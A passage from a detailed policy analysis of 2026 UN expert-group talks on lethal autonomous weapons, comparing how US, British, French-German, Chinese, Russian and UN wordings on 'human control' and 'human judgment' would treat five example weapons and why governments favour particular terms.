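The outcome is a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, under which the group was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But it contains neither the word "negotiate" nor any commitment to prohibitions and restrictions.

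Governments have not settled whether the wording will be legally binding, and this will affect their argument about the human role. A government may tolerate a broad duty to keep "control and human judgment" in a political document, but demand narrower words if the same sentence could bind its armed forces. Ireland and Norway can use the new talks to ask again for a lasting capacity to act on human judgment. They will need the agreement of governments that accepted the September wording partly because it did not clearly require that capacity.

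## Five weapons tested against each wording

Applying the official wordings to the same five weapons shows where the wordings would lead governments to different decisions. Two are real. Phalanx is a gun that defends ships against missiles, and Harpy is an Israeli drone that searches for radars and dives into them. The other three are hypothetical.

| Weapon | What it senses | What people decide, and when | How long it acts alone |
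|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun (Phalanx in automatic mode) | Fast objects approaching the ship, by radar | The crew switches on automatic mode and can stop the gun | Seconds for each target, while the mode is on |
| Harpy | Radar signals | Before launch, the crew sets the search area and the types of radar | Hours, with no recall |
| Jammed drone | One vehicle, by camera | An operator picks the vehicle on a video screen, then loses the link | The last 20 seconds |
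| Drone group | Vehicles that match a stored profile, by camera | A commander sets the profile, a box 5 km across and a 30-minute limit, and can recall the drones | Up to 30 minutes |
| Self-changing weapon | Vehicles that match a profile, by camera | A commander sets the first profile, a box and a time limit, but the software can add new types of target | One hour, with no recall |

The verdicts below are based on the US directive of January 2023, Britain's 2022 policy and JSP 936, the two-tier papers that France, Germany and five other states submitted in 2022 and 2024, China's 2022 paper, Russia's 2019 and 2024 papers, and the expert group's text of September 2026. For the practical measures in the expert group's text, they rely on descriptions by the chair and delegations. "After review" means that senior officials must approve the weapon in addition to the ordinary legal review. The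 verdicts are the author's interpretations, except where a government has commented on a similar weapon.

### The ship's gun

Every wording allows the ship's gun. The US Department of Defense directive does so through an exemption for operator-supervised ship defences, which depends on the weapon's design. The gun must be "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene", so it would still qualify if nobody were at the console, although leaving it unattended might breach the separate duty of appropriate care.

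The British government used almost the same case in 2022 to explain why it does not always require live supervision. The gun meets the standards in the two-tier papers and China's 2022 paper because the crew sets its task and can switch it off. Russia's definition of LAWS covers only unmanned machines that work without any operator involvement, so it excludes a gun that a crew switches on.

It is less clear whether the UN text treats the gun as an autonomous weapon. Paragraph 25, as Aurel Sari quotes it in EJIL: Talk!, covers systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A missile has nobody aboard, so a gun that shoots down missiles might seem to fall outside the paragraph. The December 2025 rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS did not have the phrase about loss of life at that point in the sentence.

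But before the adoption, the chair said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Phalanx is capable of hitting crewed aircraft, since a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down a crewed American plane that was towing a practice target during a 1996 exercise. The wording therefore covers Phalanx, which meets the practical measures because the ship's crew decides when it runs and can stop it. In the United Nations transcript of 1 September, the ICRC's delegate said that these measures already reflect how armed forces use "existing autonomous weapons".

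### Harpy

Harpy's crew chooses an area and the types of radar to attack there, and the weapon finds the particular radar. If it finds none, it destroys itself at the end of its flight.

Harpy is autonomous under the American directive because a type of target is not a "specific target group". It does not defend a ship or a base, so it needs both senior approvals. If the crew had located one radar and sent Harpy to hit it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. In 2018 the US delegation denied that using the similar HARM missile leaves a decision to a machine, but HARM flies for minutes, while Harpy flies for hours.

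British policy accepts setting a weapon's parameters beforehand as human involvement. The level of approval the weapon would need is harder to predict, because JSP 936 applies to AI, and a seeker that compares signals with a stored list may not count as AI. If it does, a lethal weapon that nobody can recall should receive a high risk rating and would then go to senior officials for approval.

France would probably class Harpy as partially autonomous and allow it, because the weapon cannot leave the framework its commander set. The 2022 two-tier paper is less clear. It requires communication links and the ability to deactivate a weapon "unless technically not feasible". Harpy's manufacturer has since shown this is feasible with its Harop munition, which lets an operator watch the target and break off the attack. A government would have to refuse Harpy if "feasible" refers to what engineers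 can build, but could accept it if the word refers only to Harpy as built.

Harpy, like any radar-hunting weapon with no radio link, fits neither of China's two categories. China's description of acceptable weapons therefore leaves out one that its own armed forces bought from Israel in the 1990s. Russia's definition excludes munitions and drones, and Harpy is arguably both.

Under the UN text, Harpy is an autonomous weapon because it chooses among the objects in a category. Its crew limits the targets, the area and the time, as the practical measures recommend. But Harpy may not satisfy the measure on deactivating a weapon in a timely manner, because self-destruction stops it eventually but does not help a commander who discovers a mistake after an hour. Harpy would have met the American proposal on deactivation more easily, but the chair did not change that item. Whether Harpy passes depends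 on whether self-destruction counts as timely and on whether the measures are compulsory, a question the group deliberately left open.

### The jammed drone

The jammed drone is semi-autonomous under American policy and needs no senior review, because an operator selected the vehicle and the software only provides "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets". Sari (2026) points out in a working paper that a human must make the assessment reserved to the operator.

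That changes if the vehicle disappears under trees and the drone looks for another vehicle. A drone that can do this is autonomous and would go to senior review.

Britain, France, Germany and Russia would have little reason to object to the original drone. A person chose the target, and losing the link did not alter the mission. The two-tier paper's exception for cases where deactivation is "technically not feasible" fits this drone much better than it fits Harpy, because the enemy is jamming its signal.

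Read literally, China's 2022 paper does not describe the drone as an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it in its last 20 seconds. The same reading would exclude every missile that crews cannot call back after firing, which China presumably did not intend. The drone may not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person picked its target, but the paper does not make this clear. China's softer proposal of September 2026, for deactivation capabilities "as needed", would allow the drone.

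The jammed drone falls outside the UN text's description of LAWS because a person chose the specific target. The answer is less clear if the drone also has a search mode that the operator has left off. The sentence on capability suggests that the text covers this drone, but the exclusion for targets chosen by a person suggests otherwise. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair wanted the two sentences read "together and consistently" but did not explain which prevails here. Letting the operator's choice prevail makes more sense, because otherwise the exclusion would never apply to a drone with a search mode, even when that mode was off.

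### The drone group

A commander who tells a group of drones to destroy every matching vehicle within a set area has chosen a class of targets, so the United States treats the group as autonomous and requires senior review. In Britain, software that recognises vehicles clearly falls under JSP 936, and the project's risk rating would probably send it to senior officials. The two-tier papers allow the group because the commander has fixed the types of target, the area and the time. The French ethics committee's rule on weapons that give each other tasks would also apply.

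China's description also fits the drone group if the attack complies with IHL, because the commander can recall the drones. China's wording clearly accepts the drone group but not Harpy, although civilians are far more likely to own something that looks like a military vehicle than something that emits signals like a military radar's. Recall helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Russia's definition excludes drones.

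The UN text allows the group as long as the limits hold and a person has assessed the attack. But one drone might spot a vehicle, a second identify it and a third strike it, so no single drone performs all the critical functions. Paragraph 25 addresses this by covering weapons and components "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that this phrase is looser than the "functionally integrated" components of earlier drafts and could cover any sensor that could supply data for the attack. A surveillance radar that sometimes passes data to the drones might then need a legal review as part of a weapon. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

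None of the wordings limits which vehicles the profile may describe, beyond the general duty to attack only military objectives. The ICRC (2026), in its working paper for the September session, recommended restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Under that restriction, the group could attack tanks but not pickup trucks, even where the enemy uses pickups to carry weapons.

The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. If the commander replaced the vehicle profile with one for armed people, the verdict would not change under any of the six wordings.

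### The self-changing weapon

Suppose a commander launches the last weapon to find one type of air-defence vehicle. Its software detects that lorries often travel with these vehicles, classifies the lorries as carriers of spare missiles, and adds lorries to its target profile, although some may belong to farmers. The software made this change without human approval, and nobody can contact the weapon.

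Only the French-German wording forbids this weapon outright, because the 2024 two-tier paper bans systems that modify their programme or mission "without any human validation".

The American directive has no such ban, but the weapon would have difficulty passing the senior review. The Department of Defense requires tests that include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". After the initial operational tests, its test director can also order further testing of each new operating state (a condition the software can be in). A weapon that adds lorries to its profile in mid-flight has entered a state that nobody tested. The rule that sends substantially modified weapons back to review seems to be meant for changes made by engineers, not for software that rewrites a profile during an attack. If the officials refuse approval, the directive's flow chart ends with the words "Do not develop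 or field the system."

British policy leans towards refusal, but the result is unclear. JSP 936 accepts limits of place, time or function, so restricting the weapon to a fixed area and a set period might be enough. Its footnote on "meaningful human control" is much harder to satisfy, but teams may adapt requirements they cannot meet.

The weapon picks its own types of target. Under China's wording it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable. It arguably has one of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, because it evolves beyond human expectations, but it lacks at least one other, because it still looks for particular targets. It isn't acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Russia wants human control over a weapon's functioning, and it is hard to see who has that control here. But each state would judge its own controls, and it could point to the crew's training.

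The UN text comes closer to a prohibition. Its practical measures reserve material changes for humans, and adding a type of target is an obvious example. But the group did not clearly make this measure compulsory. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also told the preparatory committee that the text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". A commander who does not know what the weapon will attack can hardly do that.

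Israel gave the best argument for permitting some changes. Its delegate said on 1 September that lawful updates may happen within "predefined legal and technical constraints" without anyone taking part in real time. This is reasonable if the constraints cover the targets. A commander could approve a closed list of military vehicles in advance and let the software decide which of them to look for. The weapon would then resemble the drone group, apart from the missing recall signal. In the case described here, nobody set such a list, so nothing prevented the software from adding ambulances after the lorries.

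### The verdicts together

| Wording | Ship's gun | Harpy | Jammed drone | Drone group | Self-changing weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Allowed (exemption for ship defence) | After review (a type of radar is not a specific group) | Allowed (operator selected the target) | After review (a class of vehicle is not a specific group) | After review (testing of new behaviour makes approval doubtful) |
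| United Kingdom | Allowed (parameters set beforehand) | After review, if it counts as AI | Allowed (a person chose the target) | After review (risk rating) | Unclear (limits may concern place or time only) |
| France and Germany | Allowed (crew sets the framework) | Unclear (exception for links and deactivation) | Allowed (a person chose the target) | Allowed (limits on targets, area and time) | Forbidden (no human validation) |
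| China | Allowed (crew can suspend it) | Unclear (nobody can suspend it) | Unclear (nobody can suspend it) | Allowed (commander can recall it) | Unclear (lacks at least one of the five features, but nobody can suspend it) |
| Russia | Allowed (outside its definition) | Allowed (outside its definition) | Allowed (outside its definition) | Allowed (outside its definition) | Unclear (the state judges its own control) |
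| UN text, 2026 | Allowed (crew can stop it) | Unclear (timely deactivation) | Allowed (people chose the specific target) | Allowed (limits and recall) | Unclear (force of the rule on changes) |

The six wordings give the same result for the ship's gun and nearly the same result for the jammed drone, where people know fairly precisely what the weapon will hit. They give different results for Harpy and the drone group because they apply different tests. The United States looks at whether a person selected a specific target, so it sends both weapons to review. China looks at whether a person can stop the weapon, so it treats the two differently.

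Some governments want a much stricter standard. Sri Lanka's delegate opposed letting people exercise control "indirectly", because this would permit attacks "without active real-time human supervision". Applied strictly, that position would rule out Harpy, the jammed drone and the self-changing weapon. It would allow the drone group only if somebody supervised it throughout.

No wording specifies how large a box may be or how often a profile may be wrong. If the drone group's box were 200 km across instead of 5 km, American and British reviewers might reject it, but no clause requires them to. The two-tier papers would forbid the larger box only if people could no longer anticipate or limit the drones' effects.

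### Swapping the noun

To test how much the nouns affect these verdicts, we can swap them and leave every other condition as it is. "Control" replaces "judgment" in the American directive, and "judgment" replaces "involvement" or "control" in the British, French-German, Chinese and Russian texts. The UN text already has both "judgment" and "control", so "human involvement" replaces the pair.

Only one of the thirty verdicts in the table changes. American officials would still exempt the ship's gun and review Harpy, because the definitions of a specific target group and of an exempt weapon do not depend on the word "judgment". The French-German paper would still forbid the self-changing weapon because it lacks human validation. Harpy would still not fit clearly into China's categories, because nobody could suspend it.

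The exception is the verdict on the self-changing weapon under Russia's wording. If Russia asked only for human judgment, a commander who had thought about the risks before launch could claim to have met the standard, so the verdict would change from unclear to allowed. The verdict depends on the noun alone because Russia attaches no firm conditions to it.

If all six texts kept their nouns but had a binding rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time, as China wrote in 2022, seventeen of the thirty verdicts would change. Harpy and the jammed drone would become forbidden under all six wordings, and the self-changing weapon under the five that do not already forbid it. The ship's gun would still pass, and so would the drone group as long as its link worked.

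This rule is probably too broad, since it bans a drone that is seconds away from a target a person chose. A binding version of the French-German rule on human validation would be more precise, because it would forbid the self-changing weapon everywhere without banning the other four.

The test understates how much the choice of noun matters, because the verdict "after review" can cover different requirements. An American official who had to confirm "appropriate levels of human control" over Harpy might ask for a radio link, while one checking for "judgment" might accept a well-prepared launch. Changing the noun in the directive could also bring the reported "human control" clause in OpenAI's contract into force, without changing any of the American verdicts in the table.

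## Why governments prefer their own word

Governments have argued over the nouns for more than a decade, although swapping them changes almost none of the decisions about the five weapons. Of the five common explanations for this, governments give the legal and operational ones. Scholars and campaigners mostly infer the inventory and bargaining explanations from what governments do. The domestic explanation rests partly on public promises and partly on inference.

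| Explanation | Premises | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Courts or other states might read "control" as a duty beyond IHL, and the government wants no such duty | Objections fade once the text denies creating a duty |
| Operational | "Control" suggests constant supervision, which fast or jammed weapons cannot have | Objections fade once the text says that control need not be constant |
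| Inventory | A strict word might outlaw weapons that the government owns or plans | Each government picks wording that its own weapons satisfy |
| Bargaining | Vague words keep options open, hold allies together and delay a treaty | Opponents of a treaty resist definitions, and allies settle on one phrase |
| Domestic | Parliaments, voters, soldiers and suppliers want reassurance | Governments choose their words for the audience, and may speak differently at home and in Geneva |

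Several of these can be true of the same government, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different things.

### Fear of a new legal duty

On the morning of 1 September 2026, the US delegate told the expert group that control and human judgment "are not and should not be legal rules or standards", according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate was concerned that the draft's broader reference to international law might be an attempt to give these concepts legal status. Australia, Israel and the Czech Republic also denied that the words create a separate standard. The legal explanation fits Türkiye best, because it joined the consensus after stating for the record that the words add nothing to existing IHL.

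The worry is reasonable, since lawyers may later give a new term a meaning its drafters did not intend. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, discusses uses of "commander" and "command responsibility" that differ from their meaning in international criminal law. It urges states to examine such terms as critically as they examined "meaningful human control".

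But if neither "control" nor "judgment" has legal status, the US fear of a new duty is a reason to keep both words out of the text. It does not explain why the United States prefers "judgment". The US delegate gave a partial explanation. In 2019, the delegate recalled, the group agreed that IHL requires people to make certain judgments in good faith, but it had "never agreed on the terminology of human control".

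Some governments want "human control" for the same reason the United States fears it. According to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, Panama's delegate wanted to keep the concept partly because someone must be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Belgium's delegate did not want the paragraphs to merely restate IHL. Varella reports that Pakistan had argued in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its words already appear in IHL.

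Russia does not fit the legal explanation. It believes existing law is sufficient but still endorses human control. This is probably because Russia leaves the methods of control to each state, so a duty of human control would require little of it.

### Fast and jammed weapons

The draft report of July 2026 offers a rough test of the operational explanation, because it said that "human judgment and control" did not imply constant direct control. If governments had mainly feared constant supervision, that sentence should have satisfied them. Türkiye's delegate valued it and asked the chair to restore it after it disappeared in August. But the United States and Israel still wanted different words, and Germany's delegate concluded that the compromise "does not work for all delegations".

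Israel can plausibly reply that people will quote the phrase without the sentence that qualifies it, but other governments had similar practical worries and still wanted "control". South Africa's delegate warned against "overly rigid formulations" because modern battlefields change quickly, yet asked for text that reflected "both human judgment and human control". Singapore's delegate objected to Ireland's words about the whole operation, not to the word "control".

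Soldiers do not use "control" to mean constant supervision either. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* notes that "meaningful human control" is not a recognised military term, and compares it with the Pentagon dictionary's entry for airspace control, which describes "capabilities and procedures" for using airspace safely and efficiently. Officers can control airspace in this sense without flying every aircraft in it. According to the article, this technical sense is unlikely to carry over once "meaningful" and "human" are added. Spain's delegate made a related point in September, saying that armies have a single chain of command, which already includes responsibility for control.

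The operational explanation therefore accounts for disputes about particular sentences, such as Ireland's proposal, better than for the choice of noun.

### Weapons already bought or planned

Britain's old definition of autonomy is the best historical evidence for the inventory explanation. In 2017 the British delegation presented it in Geneva and called for a collective definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, Britain held that an autonomous system can understand "a high level of intent". Norway had no legal definition yet but generally understood an autonomous weapon to be one that can "search for, identify, and engage targets using lethal force without human intervention". Harpy meets Norway's description, but no weapon in service met Britain's.

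Türkiye, which exports armed drones, provides more recent evidence. Its delegate opposed a limit on the number of engagements because it would be poorly suited to "coordinated multi-platform operations", in which several weapons work together, as in a drone swarm. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the delegate also said for the record that the report should not affect legitimate "research, development and industrial activities" or require anyone to share source code or training data. A government with no arms industry would have less reason to say this.

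China is the main case in which scholars have inferred that a government chose its wording to protect its own weapons. Elsa Kania pointed to the Chinese air force's contest for drone swarms, and Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute argues that China's framing leaves "considerable scope" for autonomy in practice. But few governments, whatever their motives, would propose a rule that bans their own weapons.

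A better test is to look for governments whose wording excludes weapons they own or need. China bought Harpy, yet its description of acceptable weapons does not cover it. Ukraine relies heavily on drones and faces constant jamming, so under the inventory explanation it should want loose terms, but its delegate supported specific criteria for control and opposed removing them.

Definitions and exceptions decided almost all the verdicts on the five weapons, so a government that wanted to protect its weapons would also do better to argue over those than over the choice of noun. The inventory explanation fits Britain's definition of autonomy and China's five features fairly well, but it does little to explain why either government would prefer "involvement" or "control".

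### Bargaining for options, allies and time

In 2024, British ministers refused to define autonomous weapons and said this was partly to deny supporters of a treaty a starting point. Britain had asked for a collective definition in 2017, when its preferred definition covered nothing it owned. The change of position fits both the bargaining and inventory explanations.

The United States does not fit the claim that opponents of a treaty avoid definitions, because it has published its own since 2012. In September 2026 its delegate argued that control and judgment have no legal status, so it was very important to have "a shared understanding of how these terms are being used". The delegate also proposed detailed wording on civilian harm, which a government that only wanted vagueness would have had little reason to do.

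The evidence that shared wording unites allies is mixed. Britain, the United States and many of their partners have agreed on "human involvement" in non-binding declarations. But in September, NATO members disagreed about word order. The United States and Britain supported a new order, "control and human judgment". Portugal, Norway, Belgium and Spain preferred "human judgment and control", but were willing to consider the new order as part of a package.

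A wish to delay is harder to prove from imprecise wording alone, because both opponents and supporters of a treaty had reasons to accept such wording. Russia and the United States openly oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Article 36 inferred in 2023 that both had accepted limited wording to keep other states from starting a rival process. But vague wording can also help people who want a treaty soon. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's delegate urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and said that some improvements "can wait for negotiations".

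### Reassurance at home

Britain fits the domestic explanation well. It has promised human control of these weapons, both to the House of Lords and in its own military rules, but in Geneva it supported wording in which "human" describes only "judgment". The promise seems aimed more at Parliament than at soldiers, since the June 2026 letter to all defence staff did not include it.

France and Germany also made promises to audiences at home, in a minister's speech about the Terminator and in coalition agreements. Domestic politics may explain why they renounced fully autonomous weapons so publicly, but they use "control" both at home and in Geneva, so there is no difference in wording to explain.

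The United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026, days after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Varella sees the government's hostility to AI companies' limits as context for that decision. In another article for the Lieber Institute, Mako and Aasim Al-Thani see tensions between the administration's priorities, the companies' red lines and the realities of war. The dispute with the companies may have hardened the US position, but it cannot have created it, because the Pentagon had preferred "judgment" since 2012.

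The Chinese government does not face competitive elections, but it must keep control of its army. Its leaders may therefore find the word "control" reassuring because it suggests that neither a weapon nor an officer will act without permission. This reading fits the purpose stated in the 2025 white paper. It is an inference, but it explains China's choice of noun better than the legal or operational explanations do.

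### China and the stronger noun

One might expect governments that accept the word "control" to accept stronger limits too, and Norway fits this pattern. Its delegate told the expert group that handing more tasks to machines could reduce the human role, and that people must therefore be able to direct and limit the weapon.

China is hard to classify because it wanted human control at the core of the text but looser measures than the United States did on several points. It agreed on word order with Egypt, Mexico and Sri Lanka, which all wanted firm measures.

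Russia is a second exception to the legal explanation, which makes it harder to defend the view that governments avoid the word "control" for fear of a new duty. A government that reserves the right to decide what control requires can use the word without that fear, so the legal explanation predicts American behaviour better than Chinese.

### Why "control" was acceptable for nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France have accepted the phrase "human control" for nuclear weapons. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use these weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

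The legal explanation seems to account for this, because both statements were political and created no treaty duty, but it does not account for the wording of the first version of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, published in February 2023. That version repeated the nuclear promise of "human control and involvement" but asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of military AI more generally. Because the whole document was non-binding, its legal status cannot explain why the State Department chose "control" for one subject and "judgment" for the other. The department left the nuclear sentence out of the final version that November.

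A more convincing reason is that the nuclear statements specify what people control. Biden and Xi referred to human control over the decision to use the weapon. After launch, a ballistic missile steers itself and nobody can call it back, but no one would say this breaks the promise. In the Geneva talks, "human control" could refer to the weapon, its critical functions or its effects, and governments disagree about which. Human control over a decision is close to what the United States calls human judgment over the use of force.

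The operational objection is also weaker for nuclear weapons. A president may have only minutes to decide, but makes one decision, while an air-defence system may have to engage dozens of objects in that time. Control in nuclear policy has also long included preventing unauthorised launches. Leaders in Washington and Beijing both want that, and China gives a similar purpose for controlling its other weapons.

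The inventory explanation partly fits, because none of the four governments is publicly known to want a machine to order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, although by most accounts duty officers would take the final step. Russia did not join the 2022 promise, but neither did China, which has no known equivalent of Perimeter. Diplomatic rivalry may therefore explain Russia's absence as well as Perimeter does.

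The two nuclear statements also differ in scope. The 2022 promise covers actions critical to *informing* a decision, which should include assessing warnings, while the 2024 sentence covers only the decision. A leader who ordered a launch within minutes because a computer reported incoming missiles would satisfy the 2024 sentence, despite having little more basis for judgment than an operator who presses a button when a light comes on.

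The comparison suggests that more governments might accept "human control over the decision to use force" than "human control over the weapon". The first phrase would still not satisfy Israel, which opposes requiring a human determination for each use, or Norway, which wants people to be able to act again when circumstances change.

### Leaving the words undefined on purpose

On 1 September, Ukraine's delegate said that "control" and "judgment" were "not entirely defined" in the draft, but that this was not necessarily a shortcoming because "an absence of a definition can be a deliberate strategy". The delegate added that if the group chose that strategy, it had to do so "with our eyes open", because "certain actors" could exploit a missing definition to act against the letter and spirit of IHL. Ukraine wanted to leave the two words fairly open but keep specific criteria, including a determination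 that the attack's anticipated effects will comply with the law.

Governments have good reasons to keep the standard imprecise. Under the consensus rule, a precise definition gives every government something to veto. It can also become outdated as technology changes. A definition written for one operator watching one drone would fit badly with a Chinese system in which one operator directs up to 96. Crootof sees benefits in an imprecise standard when new technology must be regulated through international consensus, but wants an "interpretive floor", a minimum that every reading must meet.

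Open terms can also help governments find out how much they agree. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the writer recalls briefing CCW delegates in December 2016 on the similarity between the American phrase about human judgment and "meaningful human control". The essay defines control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, but still holds that a weapon is impermissible if it fails to meet the resulting rules. Panama's delegate said the concept was not vague, because states had been discussing it for more than ten years.

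The argument against vague wording is that governments can agree on a word while meaning opposite things by it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague to be useful in practice, because some people think it requires a hand directly on the trigger, while others would count an engineer's coding as a degree of control. A treaty that permitted both readings would give soldiers no common instruction. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* reports that people often consider the phrase "vague, impractical, and misunderstood".

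Norway's delegate would have preferred to keep "human judgment and control" and build a common understanding of "what that means and what it does not mean". Such an understanding would be less ambitious than a full definition, but it would at least settle whether an engineer's work alone can meet the standard.

Earlier arms treaties give both sides some support:

- **"Feasible".** The CCW's amended protocol on mines, from 1996, requires feasible precautions to protect civilians and explains that these are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. The US delegate cited the protocol in September as evidence that feasibility is a normal term in this field. The word is flexible, but it qualifies a definite duty to take precautions.
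- **"Law enforcement".** The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement and does not define the term. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Only in 2021 did the parties decide that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement.
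- **"Incendiary weapon".** The CCW's 1980 protocol on these weapons does have a definition, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or cause burns. It therefore leaves out many white phosphorus munitions, which armies describe as designed to make smoke, although they can burn people just as badly.

A definition does not always help. Under the incendiary protocol, an army can design or describe a weapon so that it falls outside the protocol's definition. The word "feasible" has caused fewer difficulties, partly because commanders and courts can apply it to a particular attack, as they can the standard of the reasonable military commander.

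The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost three decades to narrow the meaning of "law enforcement", and they could do it over Russia's objections because their rules allow a vote. The CCW's consensus rule would let Russia, or any other party, block a similar decision about "control and human judgment". If governments leave those words undefined now, they may not get another chance to agree on a meaning, and until they do, each army will apply its own.
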